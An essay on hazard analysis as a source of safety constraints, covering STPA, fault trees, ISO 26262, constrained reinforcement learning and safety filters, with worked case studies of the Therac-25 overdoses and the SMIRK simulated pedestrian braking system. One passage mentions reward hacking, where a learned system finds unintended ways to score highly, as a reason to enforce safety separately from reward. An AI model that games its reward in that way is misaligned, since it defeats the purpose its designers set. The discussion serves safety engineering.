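# Hazard analysis as a source of safety constraints for AI systems

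## From hazards to safety constraints: the basic ideas

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for the ways a system could cause harm, ideally before it is built, and works out what the design must guarantee in response. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) dates the first methods of risk and reliability assessment to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. The nuclear, chemical and car industries have their own versions of hazard analysis, and in the last few years researchers have begun to apply it to AI.

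A fault tree is a diagram that breaks down one unwanted event, such as the rupture of a pressure tank, into combinations of causes joined by AND and OR. ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing harm from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it write their top-level safety requirements as "safety goals". STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding hazards in how controllers act on what they control. A controller may be a person, a team, a computer program or, as in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), an agent built on a language model.

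### Losses, hazards and the inversion rule

The vocabulary comes from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which teaches the method to practitioners. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. The stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis begins by listing what they value and restating each item as a loss. The analysis covers only the losses on this list, so the handbook tells analysts to record any they deliberately leave out.

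A hazard is a system state that, in a worst-case environment, will lead to a loss. This definition separates what engineers control from what they don't. For example, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city, which the plant's designers don't control. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard, even when the wind blows away from the city.

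Some phrases that sound like hazards don't meet this definition. "Brake failure" is a cause, and an analyst who starts from it will tend to overlook ways a vehicle with working brakes can hit something. "Aircraft in flight" is a state that could lead to a crash in bad enough conditions, but nobody wants to prevent it. Leveson and Thomas also ban the word "unsafe" in hazards. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is true of every dangerous flight and doesn't help the analyst, because a hazard should specify what "unsafe" means. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards for a whole system and splitting those into sub-hazards later if necessary.

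A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy so that a hazard does not arise, or does less harm if it does. To get a constraint of the preventive kind, the analyst inverts the hazard. The handbook's example comes from aviation:

- Hazard: aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight.
- Constraint by inversion: aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects.
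- Constraint in case the hazard occurs anyway: if aircraft do violate minimum separation, something must detect the violation and keep them from colliding.

The last line follows a different pattern, "if the hazard occurs, then...". It takes more thought because somebody has to decide what would still prevent the loss at that point. Leveson and Thomas want the constraint to state the condition and leave the means open, because committing early to one device can hide a better one, so the line deliberately does not call for a collision avoidance system.

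Inversion is nearly mechanical and adds no knowledge, so if the analyst missed a hazard, no constraint will cover it. Inversion also does not supply numbers. One constraint in the handbook requires an aircraft to decelerate within "TBD" seconds of landing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a set of rules for language models that carry out STPA, is stricter. It requires every constraint to name the controller responsible for it and to contain a measurable condition, such as a warning within 200 milliseconds of a sensor reading passing a threshold.

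That standard is harder to meet for AI than for aircraft. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the inversion rule to frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The inversion is fine, but nobody can test the constraint until someone has settled how to measure the capabilities.

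### What a constraint leaves open

A full behavioural specification states what a system should do in every situation, as well as what it must avoid. The separation constraint specifies much less, leaving route, altitude, speed and destination open as long as the required distance is kept. An engineer who writes constraints therefore has less to write and, one hopes, fewer chances to make mistakes.

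The saving matters most for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers train networks largely because nobody can list the right manoeuvre for every street scene or the right answer to every question. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the reward function comes closest to a full specification because it scores everything the program might do, but it is hard to write. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked at eight publications whose authors were willing to describe how they had arrived at their reward. In all eight cases, the authors had guessed a weighted sum of features, trained on it, and then changed the weights or features until the driving looked acceptable. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites earlier evidence that practitioners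 struggle even in Hungry-Thirsty, a toy world built around two simple needs.

An experiment in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) shows the contrast quite well, though its designers were after something else. Fourteen robotics experts wrote reward functions for a simplified driving task, revising them over four rounds. The researchers had no "true" reward to compare the results with, so they wrote seven violation criteria, among them collision and driving off the track, and counted how often each design led to a violation. They remark that they could have imposed these tests as hard constraints, but they used them only for evaluation. So the list of things to avoid was short enough to serve as a yardstick for rewards that experts needed several attempts to write. (A car that passes all seven tests may of course still drive badly.)

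Even before machine learning, software could meet its specification and still cause a loss. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors on the landing legs produce false signals when the legs unfold, but the software requirements did not include this, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI models, which may operate exactly as their developers trained them and still lead to a hazard. A one-line safety constraint, "The descent engines must not shut down above the surface", rules out the dangerous state whatever the cause.

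It is less clear whether constraints lead to fewer authoring errors. Detailed specifications do contain mistakes. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a benchmark for translating program descriptions into formal specifications, human review and a correctness proof found errors in 22 of the 300 reference problems, which are supposed to be correct. But people also make mistakes with short statements in formal logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a given set of constraints would always make a team win a simulated game of capture the flag without running into its opponents. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over stretches of time. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time on average.

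Two findings from that study matter for safety work. First, people tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Second, the length and nesting of the formulas did not significantly predict whether people judged them correctly, which gives some reason to doubt that less text means fewer errors. I would be cautious about this result because the formulas ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols and described winning as well as staying out of danger.

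Writing formal properties is no easier than reading them. In *Right or Wrong* (2024), novices expressed properties correctly 37.05% of the time in relational logic, the notation they handled best. They did worse when the properties involved quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") and time, and what they wrote was often too permissive. That is the worse error in a safety constraint, because it allows the hazard. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) adds that a property can pass the usual automated checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. None of these studies had the same people describe one system both by constraints and in full, so the claim that constraints lead to fewer errors is plausible but untested.

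### A limit in training

One way to give a learned system a constraint is to build it into the training objective. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) sets out the usual form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

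Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions, and training searches for the best one. At time step $t$, the system is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The reward $r$ measures how well that step serves the task, and the cost $c$ measures how bad it is for safety. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by probability, and $d$ is the largest average cost the designer will accept. With several hazards, the designer can give each its own cost and limit, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes.

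Language models can be trained under a similar constraint. Developers commonly tune them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that Safe RLHF adds a cost model that learns to predict harmfulness, then maximises average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit $d$. In practice, training maximises $r-\lambda(c-d)$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$ determines how heavily harm is penalised. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below.

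If training succeeds, the limit holds only on average. Suppose $c$ is 1 for a run that ends in a fatal collision and 0 for every other run, and ignore discounting. With $d=0.001$, a policy that kills someone in one run out of a thousand satisfies the constraint. Setting $d$ to zero rules this out in theory, but training estimates the average from a sample of runs, and a very rare accident may not appear in the sample.

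In the language-model case, an average can also hide a harmful response, because costs can be negative as well as positive. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from the stronger requirement that every possible response have a cost below zero, but finds this hard to solve with neural networks and limits the expected cost instead. Under that limit, a response with a cost of +5 is cancelled out by five harmless ones that score −1 each.

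Researchers have tried to tighten the limit on expected cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one method that replaces the expectation with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The high-confidence method comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which plots helpfulness against harm using reward and cost models that the researchers trained themselves. A harm that the cost model does not detect would look harmless in these plots.

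### A check at run time

The alternative is a run-time check, which is ordinary software that tests a constraint while the system runs and blocks actions that violate it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) precisely describes an ideal check, called a perfect safety filter.

A safety filter starts from a failure set, the states that must never occur. Blocking only the last step into that set would come too late. A car five metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter therefore uses a safe set, the largest set of states from which some choice of actions can avoid failure forever. Each time the policy proposes an action, the filter checks whether every state that could follow lies inside the safe set. If so, the action goes through unchanged; otherwise, the filter substitutes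 one that passes the check.

The guarantee is that every run stays out of the failure set at every step with probability one, whatever the policy proposes and however badly it has learned so far. This is much stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average. Oh and colleagues also prove that if the filter is permissive enough, the best policy under it performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy. They observed no violations during training in their experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks.

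This separation of safety from reward is useful when the reward is wrong. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also enforces hard constraints separately from the reward, and it includes test environments in which the policy that earns the most reward is unsafe. The paper argues that assuming the highest-reward policy is safe would ignore reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well.

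The proof assumes that the run starts in the safe region, that the environment's behaviour does not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. Building such a filter requires knowing what each action could lead to. The filter also needs accurate information about the system's current state. On the Mars Polar Lander, a run-time check with the right constraint would still have let the engines stop if it had used the same leg sensors, because they falsely indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground.

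### Complete relative to what?

Even a perfect filter keeps the system out of only the states that someone put in the failure set. Hazard completeness means that no hazard is missing from the list, but the term has two senses, and it is easy to prove completeness in one sense and then claim it in the other.

A list of hazards is complete relative to a model if it covers everything that can go wrong in a stated description of the system. Sometimes this kind of completeness can be proved. In STPA, a command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong duration, and Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". The claim applies only to commands in the analyst's diagram, so a command missing from the diagram won't be checked against the four categories. In the same handbook, Leveson and Thomas warn that later steps may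 uncover new hazards. They advise analysts to suspect that a hazard is missing if they find an important unsafe command that matches no hazard on the list.

Fault trees have the same limitation. Engineers can turn a fault tree into its logical complement, a "success tree", which gives conditions that guarantee the unwanted event will not occur. But Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that the original tree contains only the faults the analyst judged realistic, so the guarantee covers only those faults.

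Completeness relative to the world means that no real hazard is missing, including hazards that arise from things the model leaves out. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. This rule is sensible for a car parked on land, but on a ferry, cars move with their engines off. The devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, which blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. To find this hazard in advance, an analyst would have needed to think of ferries, and checking the device against its specification would not have suggested them.

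No proof can establish completeness in this second sense, because it would need a complete list of what might happen in the world. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* accepts this limit, and its rules forbid a language model from stating or implying that its hazard analysis is complete. The model must instead list its assumptions, the areas it did not cover and the types of hazard it may have missed, such as organisational or environmental ones.

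## Therac-25: what the fault tree of a radiation machine left out

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, and a fault tree shows which faults could violate it, or at least the ones the analyst thinks of. The analyst starts with the unwanted event, called the top event, lists its possible direct causes, and then does the same for each cause. A branch ends at a basic event, which the analyst does not break down further.

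Two kinds of gate connect the levels. Under an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur, while under an OR gate, one of them is enough. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, treats all other gates as special cases of these two. In its examples, a plant loses its on-site DC power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail (AND), and a valve can be stuck closed because of hardware failure, human error or a test (OR).

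### An invented example

An imaginary radiation machine has an interlock, a safeguard that keeps the beam off when the machine is not set up correctly. All the numbers here are invented probabilities per treatment.

- Top event: the patient receives an overdose. This requires both of the following (AND):
  - The machine is in the wrong beam mode: 1 in 10,000. Either of two faults can cause this (OR):
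    - the operator enters the wrong mode: 6 in 100,000
    - a motor jams: 4 in 100,000
  - The interlock fails: 1 in 1,000.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has two minimal cut sets: a wrong entry with a failed interlock, and a jammed motor with a failed interlock. All three faults together would also cause an overdose, but that set isn't minimal because either the wrong entry or the jammed motor could be removed and the overdose would still occur.

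At an OR gate, probabilities roughly add up. Strictly, one should subtract the probability that both events occur, but with numbers this small it makes no practical difference. At the AND gate, write $W$ for the wrong mode and $I$ for the failed interlock. Then

$$P(W\text{ and }I)=P(W)\times P(I\mid W),$$

where $P(I\mid W)$ is the probability that the interlock fails in a treatment where the mode is already wrong. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, this is still 1 in 1,000, and the overdose probability is 1 in 10 million.

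Now suppose that one program both selects the mode and performs the interlock check. In the worst case, every wrong mode comes from a defect that also disables the check, so $P(I\mid W)$ is 1 and the overdose probability rises to 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the original figure. It can't go higher, because an overdose requires a wrong mode. Even if the defect causes only 1% of wrong modes, and the interlock fails independently in the rest, the overdose probability is about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the original figure.

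Engineers call a fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common cause. Let $C$ be the shared defect, and let $W_0$ and $I_0$ be the faults that affect only the mode or only the interlock. With $+$ for OR and multiplication for AND, the tree becomes

$$(W_0+C)(I_0+C)=W_0I_0+C.$$

Multiplying out also produces $W_0C$ and $CI_0$, but these are redundant because $C$ is enough by itself. So the new tree has a minimal cut set with just one event, which the original tree did not show.

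The top event cannot occur if the design rules out at least one event in each minimal cut set, so each cut set gives rise to a requirement. For $W_0I_0$, the designer can either prevent wrong modes or make the interlock more reliable. For $C$, the designer must either show that the program has no such defect or add a safeguard that works without the program, so that an overdose again takes two faults. The resulting safety constraint might read, "The beam must stay off unless the equipment for the selected mode is in place, whatever the program commands." Inverting the hazard would have produced all of this constraint except "whatever the program commands," which comes from the cut set $C$.

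### The machine and its 1983 fault tree

The Therac-25 was a real machine of this kind. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built it to treat cancer with electrons, which reach shallow tissue, or X-rays, which go deeper. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) pieced together its history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software remains partial.

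A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the beam. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the electrons hit a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. So the main hazard was the beam running at X-ray current while the turntable was not in the X-ray position.

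The older Therac-20 guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these and relied more on software. One person had written the program over several years, building on code from the even older Therac-6.

In March 1983, AECL carried out a safety analysis in the form of a fault tree. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis rested on three assumptions:

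1. Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis did not include any that remained.
2. Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. Computer errors come from faulty hardware components or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

The second assumption is true but gives little assurance of safety, since a design error is present from the first day. The other two removed design errors from the analysis. The tree had boxes for the computer, but judging from the assumptions, these covered only hardware faults. AECL assigned a probability of $10^{-11}$ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and $4\times10^{-9}$ to "Computer selects wrong mode" without justifying either number.

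Testing could not have justified AECL's probabilities either. The company's quality assurance manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of hours, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per hour. Leveson and Turner quote the probabilities without a unit of time, but if $4\times10^{-9}$ was meant per hour, supporting it by testing would take 750 million hours without a failure, or about 85,000 years.

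### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. These patients received far more than 500 rads, but over small areas. The doses in the table are later estimates, and Leveson and Turner stress that nobody can determine the exact amounts.

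| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Loss of a breast and of the use of a shoulder and arm | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; death from cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the skipped turntable check |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but much lower than at Yakima in 1987 | Minor disability and scarring | Unknown |
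| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Death from complications of the overdose after five months | Race condition in data entry |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000, measured in a reconstruction | Death from the overdose after three weeks | Race condition in data entry |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April from complications related to the overdose | Skipped turntable check |

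A race condition is a flaw in which the result depends on the relative timing of activities that run at the same time. At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, although the prescription was for electrons, and moved to the bottom of the screen. The program began to set the beam for X-rays, which included setting several magnets and took about eight seconds. In that time the operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.

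The program should have detected the change while it was setting the magnets. But the delay routine checked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, although it had to run several times. The program therefore missed any later edit. Meanwhile, a separate task read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen also showed electrons, but the beam was still set for X-rays. The software apparently did not check that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

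The 1987 Yakima accident happened because the program sometimes skipped its check of the turntable. The operator had put the turntable in a third position, in which a mirror and a lamp show where the beam will fall and the beam should never come on. While waiting for the set-up to finish, the program ran a test routine several hundred times, adding 1 to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The one-byte counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command just as this happened, and the beam came on at full energy with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place.

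In both accidents, the same program controlled the treatment and was supposed to catch its own mistakes, so a single failure of that program could be enough to cause an accident, like the single-event cut set $C$ in the invented example.

The dose display could not alert operators to an overdose because the radiation sensors saturated under the concentrated beam and indicated a low dose. At the first Tyler accident, the console showed "Malfunction 54" and 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, so the operator pressed the "proceed" key, as was normal practice, and the patient received a second dose. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

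The older Therac-20 provides the best evidence that the interlocks mattered. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data and found the same software error as at Tyler. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off, so the error had been a nuisance for years but had hurt nobody.

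The Therac-25 used some of the Therac-20's routines, but the Therac-20's clean record was partly due to hardware that AECL left out of the new machine. The code's long service was therefore weak evidence that it was safe.

### A safety figure that hid an accident

AECL continued to trust small probabilities after the first accidents. After the Hamilton overdose, the company suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch logic and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000.

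Leveson and Turner suspect that this figure came from combining the switch's failure probability with those of the other interlocks through an AND gate. If so, it has the same weakness as the 1-in-10-million figure in the invented example, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

The claim also misled the staff at Yakima, whose machine received the modification in early September 1985. When a patient there developed striped burns after a treatment that December, the staff looked for causes other than the machine and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned. AECL also told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although it knew about Hamilton.

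### Could a fault tree have included the software?

Defenders of fault trees can reply that AECL's omission of software errors doesn't count against the method, because the method didn't require it. Two years before AECL's analysis, Vesely and colleagues allowed hardware failures, human errors and "any other pertinent events" as causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues listed software errors explicitly in their 2002 update.

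The 1981 handbook has a category that fits the Tyler accidents quite well. A command fault occurs when a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The Therac-25's routines did what their code instructed, but at the wrong time. To show how a system can go wrong without any part failing, Vesely and colleagues describe an early battle of the American Civil War in which General Beauregard sent an order and two later amendments by separate messengers, who all arrived but out of sequence.

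Plain AND and OR gates cannot represent timing, but fault trees can use a special gate for faults that cause harm only in a particular order. According to the 1981 handbook, analysts rarely need it, while the 2002 update has a chapter on failures that depend on sequence. So the reply is right about AECL's omission. The analysts could have added a box for software design errors, placed it under both the beam settings and the checks, and found the single-event cut set without knowing about any particular bug.

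They could hardly have found the bug itself this way. A box could say "operator changes the mode during the eight seconds of magnet setting, after the first check", but only someone who had already found the flaw in the code would write that. (Whether other methods prompt analysts to find more is a question for side-by-side experiments.)

Some contributing factors also fit poorly into a tree of yes-or-no events. Operators gradually learned to ignore error messages because the machine produced so many harmless ones. An analyst could include "operator resumes after a pause" as an event, but its probability would be close to 1 on this machine and would depend on how often other things went wrong. AECL had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents, which helps explain why there were six overdoses, but that omission has no obvious place in a tree for a single overdose.

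### What happens to the probabilities

Once software is in the tree, the analyst needs a probability that it will fail, which weakens the defence. Engineers can estimate how often resistors fail at random by observing many of them, but a software defect is present from the start and causes trouble whenever someone triggers it. After some practice, Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, could produce Malfunction 54 at will, so for him the probability was close to 1. For a slow typist it was close to 0, and it would have risen over the months as an operator got faster. The probability therefore depends as much on how people use the machine as on the program, and no table of component failure rates will contain it.

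AECL completed a second analysis in 1988. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar in Leveson and Turner's article, the company gave every software event a "generic failure rate" of $10^{-4}$ per hour, based on the past performance of the Therac-25's software. Leveson and Turner object that this is like giving every type of failure in a car the same rate. AECL acknowledged in its report that the results depended on the rate chosen, because a computer malfunction appeared in many of the fault trees.

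Even so, the 1988 analysis was much more useful than the one from 1983. In a companion analysis of individual component failures, AECL counted any combination of software faults as one event, and if software had started the problem, it did not rely on other software to stop it. This is the cautious way to handle a common cause, since it assumes $P(I\mid W)=1$ for every check inside the program. The trees could then show which single faults and combinations of faults led to an overdose, whatever the exact rates were.

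AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no path through the program that would spread the electron beam incorrectly or select the wrong energy, but the inspection could not provide much confidence that none existed. AECL therefore decided to back up both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer, a decision that did not require knowing how often the software failed. These interlocks were the most significant of ten hardware changes that the analysis called for.

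The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reached a similar position in February 1987. One of its directors wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and the FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of dangerously high radiation. Leveson and Turner value this circuit because it protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Its designer has to decide what level of radiation is dangerous, but doesn't have to predict which bug might cause it.

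An interlock removes the single-event cut set only if it is independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reports that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. An analyst who draws such a backup as a separate box under an AND gate and multiplies the probabilities repeats the mistake in the invented example.

Independence can also fail earlier, when engineers write the requirements. According to Leveson and Turner, the Therac-25 was fairly unusual because coding errors played a part. They say most computer-related accidents involve errors in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody considered. The Mars Polar Lander is an example. If two teams build a controller and its backup separately but from the same incomplete requirements, the omission is a common cause, and both devices can fail in the same situation.

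## Pedestrian emergency braking: from ISO 26262 to requirements on a neural network

The Therac-25 eventually got interlocks that did not depend on its software. A car that brakes for pedestrians is harder to protect this way, because the system has to detect whether the object ahead is a person. A neural network usually does this, and no simple circuit can check its output. Engineers therefore have to start from the harm they want to prevent and work out how well the network must perform.

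### Rating a hazardous event

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions. The part of the standard on the concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), places the hazard analysis right after the definition of the "item", the vehicle function under study. Analysts list how this function could go wrong. For example, an emergency brake could fail to brake, brake too weakly or brake for no reason. The consultancy Kugler Maag points out that how engineers will build the item doesn't matter at this stage.

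A malfunction is more dangerous in some driving situations than in others, so analysts combine the malfunction and the situation into a hazardous event. Kugler Maag's example is headlights that go out on a winding country road in the dark. The same fault at noon would hardly matter. Analysts then rate each hazardous event on three scales:

| Scale | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity of the injuries | S1: light or moderate; S2: severe, but survival is probable; S3: survival is uncertain, or the injuries are fatal |
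| Exposure to the situation | E1: very rare; E2: less than 1% of driving time; E3: 1–10%; E4: more than 10% |
| Controllability by the people involved | C1: at least 99% could avoid the harm; C2: 90–99%; C3: fewer than 90% |

The sum of the three numbers gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines how strictly engineers must develop and test whatever prevents the event, and D is the strictest.

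Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway when its emergency brake triggers for no reason. Another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. The first car slows by 8 metres per second every second. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. By then the first car is 12 metres per second slower and the gap has shrunk to 21 metres. The difference in speed stays the same while both cars brake, so the second car hits the first 1.75 seconds later at a relative speed of 12 metres per second (43 km/h).

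One could rate this event as follows:

- Severity: S3, because people can die in such a collision.
- Exposure: E3, assuming that cars follow this closely at high speed for 1–10% of driving time.
- Controllability: C3, because most drivers behind could not avoid the crash, and the driver in front has no time to override the brake.

The ratings sum to 9, which gives level C. They are judgements, and small disagreements change the level. An analyst who thinks the occupants would probably survive chooses S2 and gets level B, while one who thinks tailgating takes up more than 10% of driving time chooses E4 and gets level D.

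Inverting the event gives the safety goal: "The vehicle must not brake hard unless a collision is imminent (level C)." A safety goal is therefore a safety constraint with an integrity level.

This hazard has been reported on the road. According to *NHTSA*, an article in the American trucking magazine Land Line, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023. The regulator had 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a travel lane.

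### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete derivation from hazards to requirements on a neural network, along with the code and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's developers kept its operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work, as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a constant direction at less than 15 km/h.

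The developers held a hazard analysis workshop modelled on ISO 26262, which produced two hazards:

- Missed pedestrian: SMIRK fails to brake for a person. The severity is very high, but so is controllability, because the driver can still brake.
- Ghost braking: SMIRK brakes when it should not. The severity is high and the controllability very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract the braking.

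The operating domain affects these ratings. Ghost braking is dangerous mainly because of the car behind, and SMIRK's operating domain has none, so the event rated above could not happen there. Anyone using SMIRK in traffic would have to repeat the analysis for the new situations that traffic introduces.

### From one sentence to six numbers

SMIRK's only system-level safety requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The system can violate this requirement by missing a pedestrian or by braking when no collision is imminent, which is called ghost braking.

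To turn this into requirements on the network, one needs to know what the network does. SMIRK works in four steps:

1. A radar tracks objects and calculates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed.
2. If this time is below four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data. This network compresses the part of the image around the object and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unfamiliar, and SMIRK then ignores it.
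4. A few rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection survives all these checks, the car brakes with full force.

The "if" becomes a requirement to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds. The "only if" becomes a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. Neither can be tested without numbers, so Borg and colleagues add six numerical requirements:

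- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

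The range fits the four-second threshold quite well, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds. However, someone running towards that car at nearly 15 km/h would be about 94 metres away four seconds before impact, where the accuracy requirement does not apply.

The 93% has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in AMLAS, a guide to safety assurance for machine learning from the University of York, and then checked by experiment that it was workable for SMIRK. It does not follow from the severity of hitting a pedestrian or from any limit on how often that may happen.

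Other requirements are not numerical. The component must recognise pedestrians whatever their size or appearance, and in any upright pose. The developers added size and appearance only after a formal inspection of the requirements document, which suggests that the derivation can miss requirements. They limited the pose requirement to upright people, so SMIRK is not designed for someone who has fallen onto the road.

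### What the tests found

The developers trained the network on three of the simulator's eight human figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. For the final verification, engineers who had not worked on the network used three figures that were not in its training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. They also used cubes and pyramids, which should not trigger the brake. The table shows the main results, where "filter" means the check against the training data.

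| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

These scores have little bearing on the detectors of 2026, because YOLOv5 is an old network and was trained here on synthetic images. The relation between the scores and the hazards is still instructive.

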